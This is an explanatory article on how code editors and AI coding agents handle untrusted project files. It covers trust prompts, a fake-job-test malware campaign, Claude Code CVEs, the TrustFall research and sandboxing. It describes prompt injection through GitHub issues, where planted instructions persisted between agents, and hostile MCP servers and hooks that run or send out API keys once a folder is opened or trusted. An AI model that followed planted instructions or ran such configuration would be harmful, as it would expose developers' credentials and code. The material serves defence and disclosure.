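- **Codex:** in a workflow for finding duplicate issues, an attacker's instructions could persist after one agent had finished and influence the next.

The companies issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. It advised their owners to review these workflows and limit what the tokens can do. An agent that only labels issues doesn't need permission to change code. If its token lacks that permission, a successful injection can do little more than apply the wrong label.

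An approval prompt is no use here because nobody is there to answer it. A stranger can also easily try again by opening another issue, which the agent will read too.

### When no model is called

All these rates measure how models respond to planted text. The editor runs the greeting task in `.vscode/tasks.json` without involving the model, so even a model that resisted every attack in Gray Swan's benchmark would not stop it.

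Automatic approval has the same limit, because the classifier in auto mode reviews only actions that the agent proposes. It doesn't review MCP servers or hooks that the agent program starts from a project file before sending anything to the model. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099, that let commands run before the trust prompt appeared. To stop a command at that stage, the program has to wait for the user's answer to the prompt before it acts on the project's files.

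## December 2025 to July 2026: Fake job tests, and VS Code's new defaults

When Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust in 2021, it knew of no real attack that had used VS Code in this way. By the end of 2025, North Korean hackers were putting automatic tasks into fake coding tests to install malware on the computers of developers who thought they were applying for a job. This was the first well-documented criminal use of the `folderOpen` setting. Over the next six months, Microsoft changed two of VS Code's defaults. A member of its own team had said he doubted one of those changes would ever happen.

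### A job interview with a coding test

Security companies call the campaign Contagious Interview. Microsoft (2026) reported on 11 March 2026 that it had been active since at least December 2022, about three years before the attackers began using automatic tasks. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies and imitate a normal hiring process, with technical discussions, assignments and follow-up messages. In older versions, they asked candidates to run a JavaScript package or sent them to an interview website that displayed a fake error and a command to paste into a terminal to fix it.

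The newer version needs less from the victim. OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview Malware Weaponizes Microsoft VSCode Tasks* described it in November 2025. The security company NTT Security, which The Hacker News' *StoatWaffle Malware* (2026) cites, dates the group's use of it to December. The attack usually goes like this:

1. The recruiter sends the developer a link to a repository on GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket and presents it as a technical test. One example looked like a blockchain game.
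2. The developer clones the repository and opens the folder in VS Code.
3. VS Code shows the trust prompt, and the developer accepts.
4. VS Code runs the automatic task in `.vscode/tasks.json`, which fetches a malicious program and starts it.
5. The program contacts the attackers' server and waits for instructions.

*Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026), published by the security company Jamf, describes one such infection on a Mac. The task hid its output, and the program kept running if the user closed VS Code. It contacted the server every five seconds, and after about eight minutes the attackers sent it more code. The attackers changed the download address several times, once because the hosting company had taken down the previous one. GitHub later removed the repository after Jamf reported it.

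The attackers look for cryptocurrency wallets, password databases, cloud credentials and the keys that developers use to sign software. Microsoft also saw them record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy the clipboard. The recruiters approach security professionals too. Alcaraz and Solanki (2026) describe in *Contagious Interview* how a recruiter approached one of them, a security researcher, in January 2026. He had been approached before.

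In the attacks that Jamf and Microsoft report, Workspace Trust was on, and the victims accepted VS Code's prompt to trust the repository. Neither company describes a flaw in VS Code. Someone who opened the same repository in Cursor with its default settings would not have seen the prompt.

### From victims' machines to other people's projects

Jamf and Microsoft don't say how many victims there were. The best figures come from *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware*, by Trend Micro, which calls the group Void Dokkaebi. In late March 2026, Trend Micro searched public code hosting sites and found 392 task files that download malware and another 131 that launch malware disguised as a font or an image. It also found more than 750 repositories with malicious JavaScript hidden in ordinary source files.

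The number of infected developers cannot be calculated from these figures, because the attackers own some of the repositories and one victim may have infected several. The figures also exclude private repositories and those that someone had already cleaned. The clearest evidence of real victims is a script that the researchers found in 101 repositories. The attackers run it on a computer they already control, to tamper with its owner's projects.

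The infection spreads in two ways. A victim may commit the test project to their own account, or reuse part of it, and the hidden `.vscode` folder goes with it. The next person to clone that repository gets the same trust prompt and the same task. The attackers can also use their remote access to add malicious JavaScript to the victim's existing projects. Their script then rewrites the latest commit but keeps its original author, date and message, so a colleague who reads the history sees no new commit.

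Some of these projects have many users. On 2 March 2026 the attackers altered all four repositories of Neutralinojs, an open source framework for desktop applications with 8,400 stars on GitHub, and nobody noticed for three days. At least five repositories belonging to the database company DataStax contained the same kind of code around the start of February. Trend Micro suspects that the attackers first used a fake interview to trick someone who had permission to change these projects, but could not confirm it. Most contributors had probably marked the folders as trusted long before, so the trust prompt would not have protected them from the altered code.

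Trend Micro advises teams to keep the `.vscode` folder out of their repositories. That would stop the task file from spreading, but teams would lose the shared setup they committed the folder for. Requiring signed commits and blocking forced changes to a project's history is less disruptive, and it stops the script because the script cannot forge a signature.

### The dispute over the click

On 20 January 2026, Jamf posted its findings to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where they drew about 300 comments. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied that Workspace Trust "is literally the protection here which is being circumvented". He argued that VS Code had strongly warned the victims and offered them Restricted Mode, but they had chosen to trust the folder anyway.

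Critics replied that the warning describes only what might happen in any project, and that people who see it for every new folder learn to dismiss it. One developer described opening unfamiliar folders under time pressure to read a log or change a single line, without planning to run anything. Visual Studio Magazine reported that Imms called this a good point and promised to pass it on to the colleague responsible for the feature.

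Imms is right that the prompt appeared before any code ran and that refusing it would have stopped the task. He also had good reason to resist a specific warning about tasks files. Extensions can run a project's code too, so if the editor warned only about tasks, people would reasonably conclude that a project without the warning was safe.

But his description of users who "say they trust things they don't actually trust" does not fit the victims of Contagious Interview. Many of them were probably honest when they told VS Code that they trusted the authors. They had exchanged messages with those authors, perhaps spoken to them, and hoped to work for them. The fraud consists of making the author seem trustworthy, so VS Code's question about the author is the one the attackers are best prepared for.

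The critics' remedy would not have protected all these victims either. A prompt with the warning "this project will start a command as soon as you accept" might have made some candidates look at the task file, since that is odd for a coding test. Others would have accepted because the recruiter had told them to run the project.

The critics' argument is stronger for people who open a folder only to read it. Those people gain little from trusting the folder, yet the dialog appeared before they could see any of its files. The wording was also misleading. The safer option was to "browse" the folder in Restricted Mode, which wrongly suggests that editing is impossible there. Imms opened an issue about that word, and by 26 January a test version of VS Code used "Open" instead.

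A figure for how often people accept trust prompts would help settle the argument, but nobody appears to have published one. Reports on Contagious Interview cover people who accepted the prompt, but not those who opened the same repository and refused. VS Code's tests in 2021 concerned a notification that many people overlooked, so they are weak evidence about a dialog that people have to answer. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured approval prompts during a session. Trust prompts appear less often, so people may take them more seriously, but they also give people less information to judge by. Microsoft had usage data on trust decisions in 2021 and could probably provide a figure if it still collects that data.

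### Version 1.109 turns automatic tasks off

Imms worried that the new default for automatic tasks would give people a false sense of security. Microsoft introduced the default two weeks after the discussion, on 4 February, in Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026). The setting `task.allowAutomaticTasks` is now `off` by default.

Accepting the trust prompt is no longer enough for a candidate to start the malware. As with the greeting task, the command waits until the user separately allows automatic tasks. This is an improvement, because a coding test has no obvious need for a command that runs automatically, but a candidate who has just accepted the first prompt may still accept the second.

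The attackers had not relied on tasks alone. On 24 February Microsoft (2026) described repositories from a related set of fake job tests and found three ways of starting the same malware:

- **Opening the folder:** an automatic task runs once the developer trusts the project. Some versions had a backup in case VS Code restricted the task.
- **Starting the development server:** the developer runs the application to see it work, and an altered copy of a common JavaScript library fetches the malware.
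- **Starting the backend:** the part of the application that runs on a server sends the developer's environment variables to the attackers, then runs whatever code they send back.

Turning off automatic tasks blocks the first of these, except perhaps for the backup. The other two need only a developer to do the test as instructed, and they work in any editor or without one. The security company Elastic found that some developers noticed suspicious behaviour only after running the test projects, while others had pushed the code to GitHub without knowing what was in it.

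Extensions remain a problem in a trusted folder. Trend Micro lists `eslint.config.mjs`, which configures the JavaScript linter ESLint, among the files the attackers prefer to alter. The file is a program, and ESLint runs it to read the settings. A developer who has the ESLint extension may therefore run the attackers' code just by letting the editor check a file for mistakes, even if automatic tasks are turned off.

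Microsoft was also adding ways for a project to supply commands. An update to version 1.109 introduced a preview of hooks for VS Code's agents. The editor can read these hooks from Claude Code's project file, `.claude/settings.json`, so teams that use both tools can keep one set. A reviewer now has to check that file too, even if everyone on the team uses only VS Code.

Microsoft recommends that developers do job tests in a separate environment that they delete afterwards, such as a virtual machine, and never on a work computer with access to company systems. Trend Micro calls this the most effective way to prevent the first infection. It takes more work than changing a setting, and a candidate with a deadline may skip it, but it is the only measure described here that still helps when the developer has to run the code.

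### Version 1.126 opens new folders in Restricted Mode

In January several people had suggested that VS Code open every unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode and ask about trust later. Imms was willing to do this for temporary and system folders, but he wrote that he "highly doubt[ed]" it would ever happen for all unfamiliar folders. He thought it would confuse people and change too much about how they use the editor.

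Visual Studio Code 1.126, released on 24 June 2026, opens new folders in Restricted Mode by default (Visual Studio Code, 2026). It shows a banner across the top of the window instead of a dialog asking whether to trust the folder, so the user can read the files before deciding. Microsoft changed the default of `security.workspace.trust.startupPrompt` from `once` to `never`, and users who prefer the dialog can change it back.

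The three versions differ as follows for someone who opens a fake job test with the default settings:

| VS Code version | On opening the folder | After trusting it | On running the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.108 | A dialog asks about trust | The task starts the malware | The malware starts |
| 1.109 to 1.125 | A dialog asks about trust | The task waits for a second permission | The malware starts |
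| 1.126 and later | A banner appears and no answer is needed | The task waits for a second permission | The malware starts |

The June change matters most to people who don't deliberately choose whether to trust a folder. Someone who wants to read a log, or who dismisses anything that covers the screen, now stays in Restricted Mode. Before, they might have clicked through the prompt and trusted the folder. The change also lets a careful candidate look at `tasks.json` before deciding whether to trust the folder. Previously, they could do so only by first declining to trust a possible employer's folder.

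The design is close to the one Microsoft abandoned in 2021. A banner is harder to overlook than the small icons of that time, although users can dismiss it. In 2021 people wanted code completion and debugging to work in Restricted Mode, but in 2026 many of them want the agent, which VS Code does not run in that mode.

That rule gives users a strong reason to click the trust button, although clicking it enables much more than the agent. They cannot have VS Code's agent check an unfamiliar project for malicious files before they trust it, so a person or an agent somewhere else has to do the check.

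If users learn that one click on the banner turns the agent back on, many will click it as quickly as they used to accept the dialog. But they will be able to see the project's files first, and some will find a reason there not to click.

Version 1.126 also removed the Trust Parent button from the page where users manage trust. The button looked just like the Trust button beside it, so people could trust a whole folder of projects by mistake. Users can still trust a parent folder by typing its path.

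### Zed's worktree trust

Zed made Restricted Mode the default six months before VS Code did. Its developers announced the change, which they call worktree trust, on 17 December 2025 and released it in preview version 0.218.2. "Worktree" is Zed's term for a folder that is open in the editor.

Until then, Zed had run commands from a project's settings without prompting the user. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard reported two ways to exploit this through the project's settings file, `.zed/settings.json`. A command listed there as an MCP server ran as soon as someone opened the project, and one listed as a language server ran when the user opened a file in the matching programming language. The second resembles the attack that Imperva demonstrated in Cursor with a path to a PHP interpreter, except that Cursor users could have turned on a trust feature, which Zed lacked.

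In a new project, Zed now ignores that file and shows "Restricted Mode" in the title bar. Clicking it opens a dialog where the user can trust the project or leave it restricted. Zed's developers argue that a program should be safe as installed, because busy people will not read a guide to find out which settings protect them. Cursor's makers, by contrast, left Workspace Trust off by default, so users had to find it and switch it on.

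Zed stores trust decisions separately for each computer the user connects to, so trusting a folder on a laptop does not also trust a folder with the same path on a server. Its dialog has a checkbox for trusting every project in the parent folder, an option that VS Code has since made harder to reach. Users can also set `trust_all_worktrees` to `true`, a setting meant for people who work inside a virtual machine or only with their own code. If they turn it off, Zed clears the trust it granted automatically and prompts them about those projects again.

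Zed keeps the user's own AI assistant running in Restricted Mode, so someone who wants help reading a stranger's code has less reason to mark the project as trusted than they would in VS Code. The assistant may still read text planted in the project, and worktree trust doesn't protect against that.

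## February to May 2026: Agents that run commands from their own project settings

Workspace Trust and Zed's worktree trust control what the editor starts. A developer who opens a terminal in the same folder and types `claude` starts a separate program, which reads its own files from the project and shows its own trust prompt. By early 2026, project configuration for command-line agents included hooks, MCP servers, environment variables and approval settings, and researchers had found a way to abuse each of them.

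### The agent's own settings files

Claude Code reads most of a project's configuration from two files. `.mcp.json`, in the project's top folder, lists MCP servers the same way Cursor's `mcp.json` does. `.claude/settings.json` holds nearly everything else. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* tells teams to commit this second file.

This hook prints the greeting whenever someone starts Claude Code in the project:

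```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "SessionStart": [
      {
        "matcher": "startup",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "echo Hello from this project" }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `SessionStart` event triggers the hook. Other events occur once per conversation turn, or before and after every tool call, so a single hook can run hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic, Claude Code passes each hook a description of the event, and the hook can return a decision. This makes hooks a defence as well as a risk, and teams use them, for example, to stop the agent from changing production files.

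The same file can set environment variables for the session. Most are harmless, but some control Claude Code itself, including the address it sends model requests to.

The project's settings file can also contain approvals. `permissions.allow` lists tool calls that can run without an approval prompt. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every MCP server in the project's `.mcp.json`, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves servers by name. These settings let a new colleague start work with the team's database connector already running.

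If the project and the user give different values for the same setting, Claude Code normally uses the project's. This is convenient for teams, but it means developers usually can't protect themselves by choosing a safe value in their own settings file.

### Hooks that ran after a general yes

Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point published three findings about these files on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three problems. They had reported the first on 21 July 2025. Their test project contained a `SessionStart` hook that opened the calculator. When they started Claude Code, it showed a trust dialog that mentioned executing files "with your permission". They chose "Yes, proceed", and the calculator opened at once.

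The hook ran only after users answered the dialog, although some news accounts say it ran before. The dialog was flawed because it led users to expect another question. In an ordinary session, Claude Code asked before running each shell command, and Donenfeld and Vanunu had expected it to do the same for hooks. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of the security advisory, also describes the flaw as a warning that did not properly explain that "Yes, proceed" would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation.

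Anthropic completed the fix on 26 August, and GitLab lists 1.0.87 as the first repaired version. The fix made the warning clearer, but Claude Code still ran a project's hooks once the user accepted the warning.

The news accounts may have confused this with a later discovery. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, published by the code-analysis company Sonar, describes hooks that did run before the trust dialog. The command in `apiKeyHelper`, a setting that names a script for Claude Code to run at startup, also ran before the dialog. Anthropic had fixed both by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71.

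### MCP servers that started before the answer

When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested MCP servers, Claude Code already had the clearer dialog, which warned that commands in `.mcp.json` might run. They thought this would make it much harder for an attacker to persuade users to accept the dialog, so they looked for a way to run a command without the user's consent.

The researchers found that Claude Code accepted a project's approval of an MCP server in place of the user's. Their test project listed a fake MCP server that opened the calculator, and the project's own `.claude/settings.json` approved that server. When they started Claude Code, the calculator appeared on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it.

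Donenfeld and Vanunu reported this flaw on 3 September, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. It received the identifier CVE-2025-59536 on 3 October. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the flaw affected versions before 1.0.111, and the victim only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation on the day of publication. Cursor's command-line agent had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-64109.

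### A setting that exposed the API key

The third flaw concerned the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` and did not involve running a command. The variable sets the address for Claude Code's requests, which normally go to Anthropic. The researchers first set it in a project only to see what Claude Code was sending, by routing the traffic through an inspection program on their own machine.

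They saw several requests before they could respond to the trust dialog. The requests appeared to include the project's file names and recent commit messages, and each one contained the user's full API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer. If a hostile repository set the variable to an attacker's server, anyone who cloned it and started Claude Code would send the attacker their key.

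A reviewer searching the project for commands would miss this, because the setting is just a web address. Monitoring the machine for unexpected programs would also miss it, because Claude Code itself made the requests.

Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could expose a whole team's files, as well as let an attacker run up charges on the victim's account. Anthropic's API lets a company's keys share a file store, which Anthropic calls a Workspace (unrelated to the folder open in an editor). With one developer's key, the researchers could add or delete files in the store and obtain the contents of files that colleagues had uploaded. The risk therefore extended beyond the one developer's machine threatened by the hook and MCP flaws.

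The table gives the dates from Check Point's timeline and the versions from the public vulnerability records.

| Flaw | When the project's setting took effect | Reported | Fixed | First repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | After the user accepted | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 1.0.87 |
| MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | Before the user answered | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.0.111 |
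| API address (CVE-2026-21852) | Before the user answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2.0.65 |

The fix was probably available to users at least 12 days before the last date in the timeline. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852* lists only versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable, and Anthropic had reached version 2.0.71 by 16 December.

### Consent first

The second and third fixes both follow the rule that Claude Code should not run anything from a project, or connect to anything on the project's behalf, until the user has accepted the trust dialog. This rule is hard to follow because a program does many small jobs while it starts. Nizry recorded what Claude Code did before showing the dialog and found that it ran several Git commands. A project's Git configuration could make those commands run code.

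CVE-2025-59536 suggests a second rule, that a project may not approve itself. Anthropic's September fix enforced this only until the user accepted the dialog. After that, Claude Code still honoured a project's approval of its own MCP servers without asking the user about them separately.

### TrustFall: one keypress in four tools

The security company Adversa AI built its next demonstration on that gap. *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, describes a project that lists an MCP server and approves that server in its own settings. The user starts Claude Code and presses Enter at the trust dialog, where "Yes, I trust this folder" is already selected. The server then starts as an ordinary process with all the user's permissions.

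The model is not involved in this. The project does not need to contain a script file, because `.mcp.json` can hold a short program in the server's arguments. A scanner that looks only for suspicious script files would miss that program.

Adversa AI then tested three other command-line agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All of them could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the folder, and all of them selected the accepting answer in advance. Only the text of the dialogs differed:

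| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP? | Does it list the servers? | Answer selected in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust this folder |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Claude Code's dialog had become less specific. Before version 2.1, it included a warning that `.mcp.json` could execute code and a third option, to trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off. The newer dialog had the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a note that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Anthropic had fixed the 2025 hooks flaw by improving the dialog's wording, and a later redesign removed part of that improvement. A fix that depends on wording is easy to lose this way, because whoever rewrites the text may not know why a sentence was there.

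Adversa AI also objects to the word "here", because an MCP server can read files anywhere the user can. The criticism is fair, since someone could reasonably take the sentence to mean that Claude Code would stay inside the folder.

Gemini CLI's dialog is the most informative of the four, but the server names it lists are of limited help because the attacker chooses them. In Adversa AI's example, the hostile server is called `linter`. If the dialog showed the command each server would run, users could check that. Some would not understand the command, but they might still notice that a supposed linter was contacting a server.

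### When no dialog appears

The attacks on developers' own machines worked only if someone pressed Enter at a dialog. Claude Code also runs unattended in GitHub workflows, usually through Anthropic's official GitHub Action. Those sessions have no terminal to show the dialog in, so Claude Code skipped it.

An attacker could therefore open a pull request containing an `.mcp.json` file that specified a hostile server. When the workflow ran Claude Code on that branch, the server started and could read any credentials on the machine. The attacker did not need to include the approval settings, because the GitHub Action turned on project MCP servers automatically. Adversa AI tested this on its own repository. The server sent the machine's environment variables, including a fake secret planted for the test, to an address the researchers controlled. What a real attacker could steal would depend on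 which secrets the project's owners had made available to the workflow.

Unlike the attacks on GitHub workflows that Novee Security reported that August, this one does not need the agent to follow planted text.

Adversa AI mainly advises against running Claude Code unattended on pull requests from people the project doesn't already trust. Teams that need automation can run it after a person has reviewed and merged the change. They can also block any pull request that changes `.mcp.json` until someone has read it, and keep production credentials off machines that run the agent. Anyone who has already run Claude Code unattended on outside code should consider replacing the credentials it could reach, even if the session log looks clean, because a hostile server starts before the first visible prompt.

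By October 2026 Anthropic had narrowed the gap. It says that an unattended session started with `claude -p` still never shows the trust dialog, but that Claude Code doesn't apply some of the project's configuration in such a session, including its `allow` rules, unless someone has already trusted that exact folder. Other content from the repository still takes effect, so Anthropic advises people to decide what the session may run before starting it in a repository they didn't write, for example by loading only their own settings with `--setting-sources user`.

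Claude Code is stricter with background sessions, which a user starts with `claude --bg`. If nobody has trusted the folder and no dialog can appear, it exits with an error. Applying that rule to all unattended sessions would be safer, but it would stop many existing workflows until their owners marked the folder as trusted.

### Does pressing Enter count as consent?

Anthropic reviewed the TrustFall report and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. It regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who accepts has consented to everything in `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json`. CVE-2025-59536 broke that boundary because the command ran before the user accepted. TrustFall's command ran after the user accepted, which Anthropic considers the intended behaviour.

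Daniel Imms had made much the same argument for VS Code in January. The report includes no comparable statement from Google, Cursor or GitHub, because Adversa AI tested their tools only after Anthropic replied. By then, Adversa AI had concluded that it was looking at an industry-wide convention, and that reporting it to vendors one at a time made little sense.

Anthropic has a good case for its position. Someone who trusts a project usually goes on to install its packages and run its tests, and either step can execute whatever the project's author wrote. Blocking MCP servers alone would leave those routes open. Asking separately about every server, hook and script would also bring back the long series of prompts that users stop reading.

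Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but complains that the dialog gave users too little information to make an informed decision. The best evidence for this is how Claude Code treated another setting. At the time, if a project's settings file requested `bypassPermissions`, the mode that removes approval prompts, Claude Code showed a second warning in red with "No, exit" already selected. A project that approved its own MCP servers triggered no such warning, although those servers run immediately, without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the program and that the extra warning was an additional layer of defence. This explains how the difference arose, but users still got the stronger warning for what was arguably the smaller risk.

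Adversa AI is also certain that people who saw the new dialog were not making an informed choice. This is plausible, but the company compared the wording of dialogs and did not test users. A more detailed dialog might have changed few decisions, because many people accept the default option. Changing the default to "No" might affect more decisions than adding another sentence.

The two security companies also disagree about the approval settings. Adversa AI sees no legitimate reason to commit them to a repository and wants Claude Code to ignore any it finds in one. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe a legitimate use, which is giving a whole team the same tools without manual setup. Adversa AI's proposal would preserve most of that benefit, since each developer would only need to approve the team's servers once in their own settings.

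Anthropic has moved towards stricter rules for other settings, under which a project's files can restrict the agent but need someone else's agreement to give it more freedom. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored a project's request for `bypassPermissions`. A project's `allow` rules take effect only after the user accepts the trust dialog, which now lists them. Its `deny` rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent. Anthropic's *Settings reference* describes similar limits for the sandbox, so a project's files can't turn off its restrictions on disk access.

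`.claude/settings.local.json` normally holds a developer's own choices for one project, including approvals they gave earlier, so Claude Code applied its rules without waiting for the user to trust the folder. Adversa AI pointed out that an attacker can put a file with that name in a repository. Claude Code now checks whether Git is tracking the file and, if so, treats it as part of the project. Running Git in a hostile folder can itself execute code, so Claude Code normally waits for the user to trust the folder before checking, and doesn't apply the file's rules until then.

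Claude Code also avoids one of VS Code's weaknesses. Trusting a folder does not extend that trust to a separate Git repository inside it, so a developer who trusts `~/code` still sees a dialog for an interview test cloned there. The developer would see no new dialog for a zip archive unpacked there unless it contained a Git repository.

### Settings that a project cannot override

Companies can avoid relying on each developer's answer by using managed settings, which Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* places above the user's settings, the project's and the command line, with a few exceptions where a stricter value still counts. An administrator can put them in a system folder on each machine, distribute them with device management software, or publish them from Anthropic's web console. Developers who administer their own computers can create the file too. On Linux it is `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json`,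 and a cautious version might contain:

```json
{
  "enableAllProjectMcpServers": false,
  "allowManagedHooksOnly": true,
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

The first line stops a project from approving all its MCP servers at once. The second, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, blocks hooks from user and project settings, including the greeting hook. It also blocks any project hooks that format code or protect production files, so the company has to supply replacements. The third makes Claude Code ignore `allow` rules from the project and the developer's own rules. The last stops anyone from using the mode without approval prompts.

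These lines still let a project approve its servers by name with `enabledMcpjsonServers`. Adversa AI recommends giving that setting an empty list in the managed file, but this may not work. According to Anthropic's guide to settings files, Claude Code combines lists from different files, and this list is not among the exceptions, so a project could probably still add its server's name. A separate file called `managed-mcp.json` is safer because it takes exclusive control of which MCP servers Claude Code uses.

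Administrators can also lose a policy without noticing. If a machine receives managed settings from more than one source, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked one and ignores almost everything in the others. The web console outranks a file on the machine. If a security team installs the file above and a colleague later sets a default model in the console, the console's policy replaces the file's, and developers' machines go back to running project hooks. Claude Code gives no warning, though its `/status` command shows which source it is using. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to set it to merge the sources instead.

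No single way of delivering a policy covers every kind of session. Sessions that run on Anthropic's cloud machines can't read a file on the developer's laptop, so they need a policy from the console. Cowork, the part of Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, never fetches the console's policy, so it needs one on the device. Claude Code doesn't fetch the console's policy either when a company connects to the model through another provider. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, the console also can't give different policies to different groups or distribute `managed-mcp.json`.

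Few companies may have got far enough to face these problems, though the evidence here is only one firm's impression. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said his firm had not often seen secure managed settings in use and had more often seen the opposite.

### One hook file, several tools

Managed settings for Claude Code apply only to Claude Code, but VS Code has also read a project's hooks since an update to version 1.109. It uses the same hook format as Claude Code and Copilot CLI, and supports eight events. It also reads Claude's instruction files, skills and agent definitions.

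The greeting hook can therefore run both when a developer starts Claude Code in a terminal and when they start a session with VS Code's agent. Each program keeps its own record of trusted folders. A developer who refuses to trust a project in Claude Code may already have trusted it in VS Code, perhaps months earlier, before anyone added the hook.

Blocking project hooks through Claude Code's managed settings may not block them in VS Code's built-in agent. Anthropic's list of places where those settings apply includes its own VS Code extension but not the built-in agent. VS Code has a separate setting for hooks, `chat.hooks.enabled`, which administrators would also need to check.

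## 2026: Confining the agent's commands in a sandbox

Trust prompts, approval prompts and managed settings help determine whether a command may start. A sandbox limits what the command can reach once it is running. The operating system enforces these limits even if planted text has misled the model or a user has approved the command without reading it.

The command `npm run greet` doesn't show what the script behind it will do. NVIDIA points out that an agent program can inspect a command before starting it but can't control the programs that the command launches. Operating-system rules cover both the command and those programs. If the rules deny access to `~/.ssh`, neither the script nor any program it starts can open the keys there.

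File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a misled agent could send out any keys it can read, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system to get network access. A sandbox may also need to stop a command from acting through other programs. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox by default blocks Apple Events, the messages that let one application control another, because a command could otherwise use them to launch an application outside the sandbox.

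### Kinds of sandbox and what they cost

The lightest kind of sandbox applies operating-system rules to one process and everything it starts. macOS has Seatbelt built in for this. On Linux, agent makers use Landlock, which restricts access to files, or bubblewrap, which gives a process its own limited view of the system. The agent can use the tools the developer has already installed, though some of them fail. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, Docker does not work and most database drivers can't connect, even to a server the user has allowed. Users can exempt such commands from the sandbox, but the commands then run with the user's full access.

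A container has its own files and installed programs but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. A virtual machine has its own kernel. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* explains that flaws in the shared kernel have allowed real escapes from containers. To escape from a virtual machine, an attacker must first break a separation that the hardware enforces.

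Cursor's developers considered containers and virtual machines for Macs but rejected both. Haugland (2026) writes in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and that virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. The developers chose Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses. Docker accepted the drawbacks of virtual machines in return for stronger separation. In January, it introduced disposable virtual machines for coding agents on macOS and Windows (Docker, 2026). An agent can install packages or delete files inside one without affecting the rest of the computer.

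The agent can also work on a remote machine. GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes* describes short-lived Linux environments that GitHub hosts for Copilot. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex can use the network and any secrets the project needs during setup. It then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the machine from the internet before the agent starts. A remote agent can't reach files on the developer's laptop, but the developer has to send the code to the provider. Microsoft warns in Visual Studio Code's security guide that uncommitted changes aren't sent automatically.

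Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the effort of setting up each kind:

| Kind | What the agent still shares with the developer's machine | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on shell commands | The kernel, installed tools and most readable files | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the user connects | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and any folders the user connects | High |
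| Remote machine | Nothing on the laptop | None, but requires a subscription |

### VS Code's terminal sandbox

Microsoft added an experimental sandbox for the agent's terminal commands in VS Code 1.109, the February 2026 release that also turned automatic tasks off by default. Users had to turn the sandbox on with the setting `chat.tools.terminal.sandbox.enabled`. According to the release notes, a sandboxed command could read and write in its current working directory, normally the project folder, and could connect only to websites the user had allowed.

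VS Code ran these commands without the usual approval prompt, on the grounds that they were in a controlled environment. If the agent proposed `echo Hello from this project`, the command ran immediately. A command to download malware would also have started immediately, but it would have failed when it tried to connect.

The first version worked only on macOS and Linux, and turning on the settings in Windows had no effect. By April, GitHub had announced that VS Code could also run local MCP servers in a sandbox, again only on macOS and Linux. Windows support came on 2 June, when GitHub (2026) released a public preview of local sandboxes for Copilot on all three systems. At first, the preview sandboxed only shell commands.

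According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, in late 2026 the sandbox is in preview on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a Linux system that runs inside Windows), and is still experimental on Windows itself. The setting that turns it on is now called `chat.agent.sandbox.enabled`. Once enabled, the sandbox stays on when the user chooses Autopilot or approves every tool in advance, unlike in version 1.122.

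Turning on the sandbox no longer blocks outbound connections by default, so users have to restrict them separately, as VS Code's guide to trust and safety explains. The default probably changed because many ordinary development commands download packages. But VS Code can still run sandboxed commands without a prompt, even if the user has written a rule that requires one. Someone who turns on the sandbox and changes nothing else may therefore have unreviewed commands running with internet access. The file limits protect the user's SSH keys, but a hostile command could still send out the project's source code and any tokens stored in it.

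### How Claude Code, Codex and Cursor compare

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let sandboxed commands write to the project folder and to temporary folders. Their other defaults differ:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network access for commands | The user approves each new site | Off | A built-in list of common development sites |
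| Windows support | Only through WSL2 | Built in, or through WSL2 | Only through WSL2 |

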